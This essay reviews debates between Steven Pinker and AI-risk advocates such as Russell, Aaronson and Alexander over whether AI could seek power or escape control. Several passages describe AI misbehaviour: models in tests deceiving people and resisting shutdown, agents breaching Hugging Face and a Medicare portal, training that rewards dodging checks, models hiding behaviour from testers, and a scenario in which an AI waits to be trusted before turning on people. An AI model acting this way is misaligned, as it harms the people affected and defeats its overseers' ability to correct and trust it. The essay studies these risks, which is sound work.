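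Russell wants machines to account for their uncertainty about what people want. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off, because someone reaching for the switch suggests that it has misjudged their wishes. He admitted that this approach has problems, since a machine might learn to change people's preferences instead of serving them.

Pinker's best reply was that if the world is too complicated for engineers to foresee every failure, it is also too complicated for a machine to outwit everyone flawlessly. This is a strong point against stories in which an AI's every plan succeeds, but a machine can do great damage even if some of its plans fail.

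Pinker and Russell both conceded points. Pinker accepted that a powerful optimizer with a single goal would be dangerous, and said that he had perhaps overestimated the common sense of the AI community. Russell did not think it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because he expected early warnings and thought people would either find a way to make AI safe or severely restrict it. Pinker said at the end that most of his assessment of AI agreed with Russell's.

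Pinker and Russell still disagreed about how to respond to a danger both considered unlikely. Pinker objected to the word "existential" and thought clever people were wasting effort that should go to climate change, pandemics and nuclear war. He compared fear of AI to fear of toxic killer gerbils, which nobody can prove impossible. Russell replied that if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year breeding killer gerbils, it would be reasonable to ask whether that was a good idea. He also doubted that testing would catch the problem in time. He said Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of multiplications and still missed an error in the circuit.

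### Is this the standard skeptical position?

The argument about dominance is common, but published lists of skeptical arguments don't treat it as the main one or as Pinker's in particular. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, sorts about three dozen objections into six groups. One objection, which Yampolskiy credits to LeCun, is that drives for self-preservation and control "have to be programmed in". Pinker appears in a footnote, which traces the insult "paranoid" to a comment on one of his articles. Ng's joke about Mars would belong under a different heading, "Too Far", which covers the view that the danger is too distant to work on. Pinker is easier to find in *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), which lists both his Popular Science article and Torres's critique in its references.

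In a passage from *Human Compatible* that Yampolskiy quotes, Russell also sorts objectors into those who deny the problem, those who deflect attention from it and those who offer an instant solution. In another list, he includes the advice not to give machines human goals like self-preservation as a flawed suggestion for making AI safe. That is fair to LeCun, who presents his view as a plan for building machines, but it fits Pinker less well, because he mainly argues that the fear was a mistake to begin with.

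Pinker may have become the usual opponent partly because skeptics have published little academic work, so critics looking for someone to answer often end up with a famous, quotable author. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found hardly any scholarly publications that develop the skeptical side systematically, and drew the arguments it examined from popular media.

This leaves out how machines that tried to take over would manage to kill every human being. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, raised that question in a September 2026 post answering Jacob Coxon's televised warning that humanity might not survive the next five years. Marcus doubts that machines are trying to take over now or will be soon, but he thinks that even if they were, and were superintelligent, nobody has explained well how they would kill everyone.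 He adds that people who imagine a war between humans and machines know very little about how wars work. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) makes a more practical complaint, that Coxon didn't say what people should do about the danger.

The coffee robot example doesn't answer Marcus, because it supplies a motive and he is asking about the means. But his argument only addresses extinction, and people could permanently lose control of the future without all being killed. Marcus is still concerned about AI. In 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a pause in AI development but not the later statement on extinction risk, as CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) reported.

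People who warn of AI risk sometimes suspect that skeptics have never heard the reply to Pinker. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by asking 111 AI experts how well they knew certain terms. Only 21 percent knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, while 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard of it. (The paper's abstract says that only 21 percent "had heard of" the term, which its results don't support.) People who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). The correlation also doesn't show whether learning the idea made people worry or worrying led them to read about it.

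Unfamiliarity with the argument doesn't explain why the best-known skeptics reject it. LeCun told Russell that he understood the argument and rejected it, and Pinker described it on the podcast before calling it fallacious. Many of Field's respondents seem to have reached the idea without knowing its name, since 51 percent agreed that self-preservation and control drives would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. Pinker and LeCun's view that such drives have to be built in was therefore a minority view in this sample. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted took part, and those already interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply.

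## What the two sides still dispute, and the evidence

On 20 September 2026, Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, challenged Pinker on X to a public debate, saying he had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous". Pinker declined six days later. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), he argued that formal debates reward one-liners and reduce a complicated question to two sides, and that bets should be about predictions people can check. Alexander replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) that he agreed about debates but hadn't proposed one to find the truth. He considered Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable".

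Pinker's long answer came on 23 November, four days before his interview with Shermer. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, began with the ending of "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander co-wrote in April 2025, in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. He noted that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three, and that 2027, which the forecasters had called the most likely year, was six weeks away. (The passage he quotes puts the killing in mid-2030, so 2027 can't be their date for extinction.)

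### Can a machine that never evolved seek power?

Pinker gave the best short version of his case in June 2022, in an essay Aaronson published in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*. He wrote that a goal "must be exogenously built into a system", meaning it has to come from outside. Natural selection did not produce chatbots, so it is hard to see where a wish for power would come from unless an engineer added one.

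Even if evolution explains why humans seek dominance, a language model could learn to imitate that motive from human writing. Language models learn by predicting text, and people have written a great deal about ambition, betrayal and staying alive, as well as many stories about machines that rebel. Pinker called the language model GPT-3 "fundamentally a text extrapolator", and on that view a model that produces a villain's lines is only continuing a story. This reply is reasonable for a program that only writes, but weaker for an agent that can run the commands it writes, because sabotage does the same damage whether or not the agent is imitating a character.

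Training toward goals is another possible source. Developers give models tasks and reinforce whatever led to success. If getting extra access or avoiding a check helped with enough tasks, training would strengthen those habits even if nobody asked for them. Like natural selection, this process keeps what worked, though it involves no rivals or offspring. Robbins, whose commentary is a satire in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, describes Alexander as believing that a machine can have goals its builders never intended. Pinker had told Fridman the opposite, that an AI's goals would be whatever people set them to be.

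Tests in 2025 and 2026 found that some advanced models would deceive people or resist shutdown in situations researchers had set up. Pinker's 2022 essay suggests he would see this behavior as a fault to fix, not as a sign of ambition. He expected AI to bring many separate hazards, each needing its own mix of "policies and patches", as falls, fires and drownings do. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, takes a similar view of a real incident, in which an OpenAI agent breached a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance program for older people. Korman considers the danger mundane and thinks the AI companies' fixation on "a coming machine god" is making it worse.

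A behavior can be both a fault and a way of seeking power. If a model resisted correction, that fault would be harder to fix than most because it would get in the way of its own repair. The "AI 2027" story also doesn't depend on a drive to dominate, since its AI kills people because they have become "too much of an impediment" to its expansion.

Experiments could help to identify where models' power-seeking comes from. If models copy it from text, it should sometimes appear where it doesn't help with the task, and removing stories about power-seeking from the training data should reduce it. If it comes from training toward goals, it should appear mainly where access or survival helps. Whether developers can correct the behavior matters more for Pinker's larger argument. His comparison with ordinary safety problems will look good if developers can train the behavior away and it stays away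 in more capable models, but the comparison fails if models only learn to hide it from testers.

### Is intelligence one quantity that can pass the human level?

In the 2022 essay, Pinker called "general intelligence" meaningless when applied to machines. He defined intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". He concluded that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, since a basketball strategy that is clever for a team that wants to win can be stupid for one that wants to lose. He expected "better and better gadgets" rather than superintelligence.

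Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of superintelligence, but he offered the example of an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. If the brain is a kind of computer, a program could in principle simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. He concluded that superintelligence is possible, and that whether anyone can build it is an engineering question.

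Pinker replied that nobody was building AI by simulating Einstein at high speed, and that Einstein was brilliant only at some things. He also doubted that speed would help much, since the number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each added unit of complexity doubles the number of theories to check, a machine that checks them a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more units, because 2^10 is 1,024. Aaronson answered in the comments that the simulated Einstein would have the real one's talent for finding promising theories as well as the extra speed. This is a good answer, since Einstein didn't find relativity by checking every theory.

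Pinker's point that science has to wait for experiments is stronger. Faster thinking doesn't make particle accelerators or clinical trials produce data any sooner. If a research project is half thinking and half waiting for results, thinking a thousand times faster cuts the total time by only about half. That limits how quickly an AI could transform science, but it doesn't show that people would keep up with it.

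In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson (2022) also asked Pinker a question from the writer Sarah Constantin, which was why someone who accepts the g factor in humans shouldn't imagine a g well above the human range. Pinker answered that g measures differences among people and reveals almost nothing about how minds work. Cars with more powerful engines may also tend to have better sound systems, but nobody can use that correlation to design a supervehicle. He also compared superintelligence to a superpower, since the fact that anyone would recognize Superman doesn't mean any real physiology could produce him.

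Aaronson replied that this changed the subject from whether superintelligence makes sense to whether it is physically possible. He saw no reason to expect the human brain to be near the physical limit, because the birth canal, the need to move around and a shortage of energy restricted its size, and evolution had not shaped it for algebraic number theory.

In 2026, Alexander tried to argue without a theory of intelligence. He wrote that GPT-6 is smarter than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be smarter than GPT-6, and that at some point these systems will be smarter than people. The conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because the systems could keep getting smarter without reaching human level. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but he says nobody has a good argument that it will do so just below human ability. Aaronson's point about the brain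 supports this claim.

Alexander also used Pinker's own forecasts against him. In 2022, Marcus had pointed out that GPT-3 failed at questions such as how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. Alexander predicted that later versions would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker doubted it. GPT-4 could answer the question, and Alexander wrote that by October 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had solved Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Alexander overstates Pinker's certainty, since Pinker wrote "Perhaps, though I doubt it". Pinker had also written that success on such questions would not show that the models were approaching general intelligence, but he did expect less progress than there was.

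Alexander argues that general ability isn't unique to humans, citing research that found something like g in rats, primates and birds. He adds that the AI models that are best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without special training in those skills. Pinker's car example is a partial answer, because separate abilities can improve together when developers add more data and computing power. But Alexander's argument doesn't require a single underlying ability, since a machine that surpassed people at most important tasks would raise the same worries even if it used a thousand separate mechanisms.

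In 2022 Aaronson listed original mathematical proofs among the developments that might clarify the question by the end of the decade, and AI now produces them. But Pinker's point about experiments matters least in mathematics, because a proof doesn't need a laboratory. Results on office work and laboratory research from the next few generations of models will therefore be more informative than another proof. If the same model met professional standards in many unrelated jobs, it would be hard to keep calling it a gadget.

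### Can safeguards keep pace?

In 2015 Pinker called progress in AI "hype-defyingly slow" and concluded that engineers would have plenty of time to add precautions. Anyone who still relies on safeguards now has to defend them without assuming that progress is slow.

Pinker's accident statistics don't fill the gap very well, because engineers and governments learned from accidents only after many people had died in them. Faster progress also leaves less time to learn. If a government needs three years to understand a type of failure and bring in a rule against it, and developers release a new generation of models every year, three more generations will come out before the rule takes effect.

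Pinker has another argument that doesn't depend on slow progress. According to Robbins, he sees AI's reliance on chips and electricity that people produce as insurance against an apocalypse. Alexander expects people to hand over control voluntarily. "AI 2027" describes how that might happen. The AI waits until its makers believe they have solved alignment, and it helps to cure most diseases and end poverty before it turns on anyone. Pinker's insurance would hold for as long as people controlled the factories and power stations, but they would have reasons to give that control to an AI that seemed safe and useful.

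Robbins also mentions liability among Pinker's safeguards. Making companies pay for the harm they cause gives them a reason to be careful even when regulators can't predict what will go wrong. Liability works less well for disasters that would cost more than a company owns, and it doesn't work for one that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to sue.

Some people who warn about AI risk want to return to the slow progress that Pinker once took for granted. Alexander explains in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that people at AI companies have suggested that developers coordinate to slow down. According to Robbins, Alexander favors limits on computing power and sees two possible futures, one in which alignment research succeeds and one with a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours. Pinker could support a slower pace without accepting Alexander's estimate of the risk, because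 he has always assumed that engineers would have time to test and correct their work.

The incidents of 2026 partly support each side. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and a Medicare portal, so developers had not put adequate protections in place beforehand. But people discovered both breaches and could respond. Pinker's confidence would be easier to share if developers fixed each type of failure before releasing a more capable model and the failures did not recur.

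### Does the origin of a fear count against it?

Alexander was angry about what he saw as personal attacks, as well as Pinker's arguments. He wrote on X that Pinker's main contributions had been saying, or boosting others who said, that "we're only scared of AI because we're male", that people with "unconventional lifestyles" can't be trusted and that they should be laughed out of the room. Pinker apologized for any inadvertent offense but denied the charge. He said he had never publicly criticized Alexander, let alone called him "paranoid" or a "weird moron". He stood by calling most of the doom scenarios preposterous, and said attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

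Pinker is right about that difference, and Alexander's paraphrase goes too far. The alpha-male line is mainly about the psychology that people imagine in machines, and a woman could imagine it too. But Pinker's denial doesn't fully answer the complaint, because Alexander had also accused him of spreading other people's insults. Pinker also goes beyond criticizing a scenario when he alleges projection, since he is trying to explain why people find the scenario believable.

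Explaining why clever people are alarmed about AI can weaken their alarm as evidence of danger. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the danger is real, then learns that many clever people are alarmed. If those people would be alarmed 90 percent of the time when a danger is real and 30 percent of the time when it isn't, their alarm raises the estimate to about 14 percent. Now suppose Pinker shows that they would be alarmed 90 percent of the time either way. Their alarm is then no longer evidence, and the estimate returns to 5 percent. It doesn't fall further, because an explanation of people's alarm provides no evidence about the machines.

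It also doesn't answer their arguments. If robots in a story rebel because they resent their masters, Pinker can fairly object that the writer has given them human feelings. But the coffee robot has no such feelings, and anyone can check the arithmetic in the example without knowing who wrote it or why.

Commentators offered another explanation of this kind in October, suggesting that AI companies were spreading fear to raise their share prices or win favorable regulation. Alexander replied that experts outside the companies are just as worried, and that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He cited a 2024 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. Over half saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and 72 percent wanted more priority for safety research.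 This is good evidence against the commercial explanation but not against projection, because academics can read human motives into machines as easily as anyone else.

Marcus rejected Coxon's warning but objected to what he called attempts to assassinate Coxon's character, including false claims about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic. He thought Coxon was in a position to describe what people at the AI companies believed, and that some of the rest was speculation. Alexander was less careful to separate the person from the claim when he wrote of wanting to watch Pinker "squirm" on stage. Pinker's poor forecasts are a reason to give his next one less weight, but his argument about motives still has to be answered separately.

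### Where they agree

Robbins found that both men consider AI dangerous, want governments to regulate it and oppose banning it. Pinker's September letter has the subheading "The dangers of AI are real, but doomerism may be counterproductive". In 2022 he had already listed mass unemployment, unfair sorting of people by their data and deliberate deception among the dangers he took seriously.

Pinker told Alexander that they "agree on almost everything". He doesn't object to safety work as such. In 2022 he told Aaronson that he was "all for safety", but worried that the talent going into it would be wasted if researchers started from a woolly idea of intelligence. The subtitle of his November essay ends with "the difference between AI safety and AI doom".
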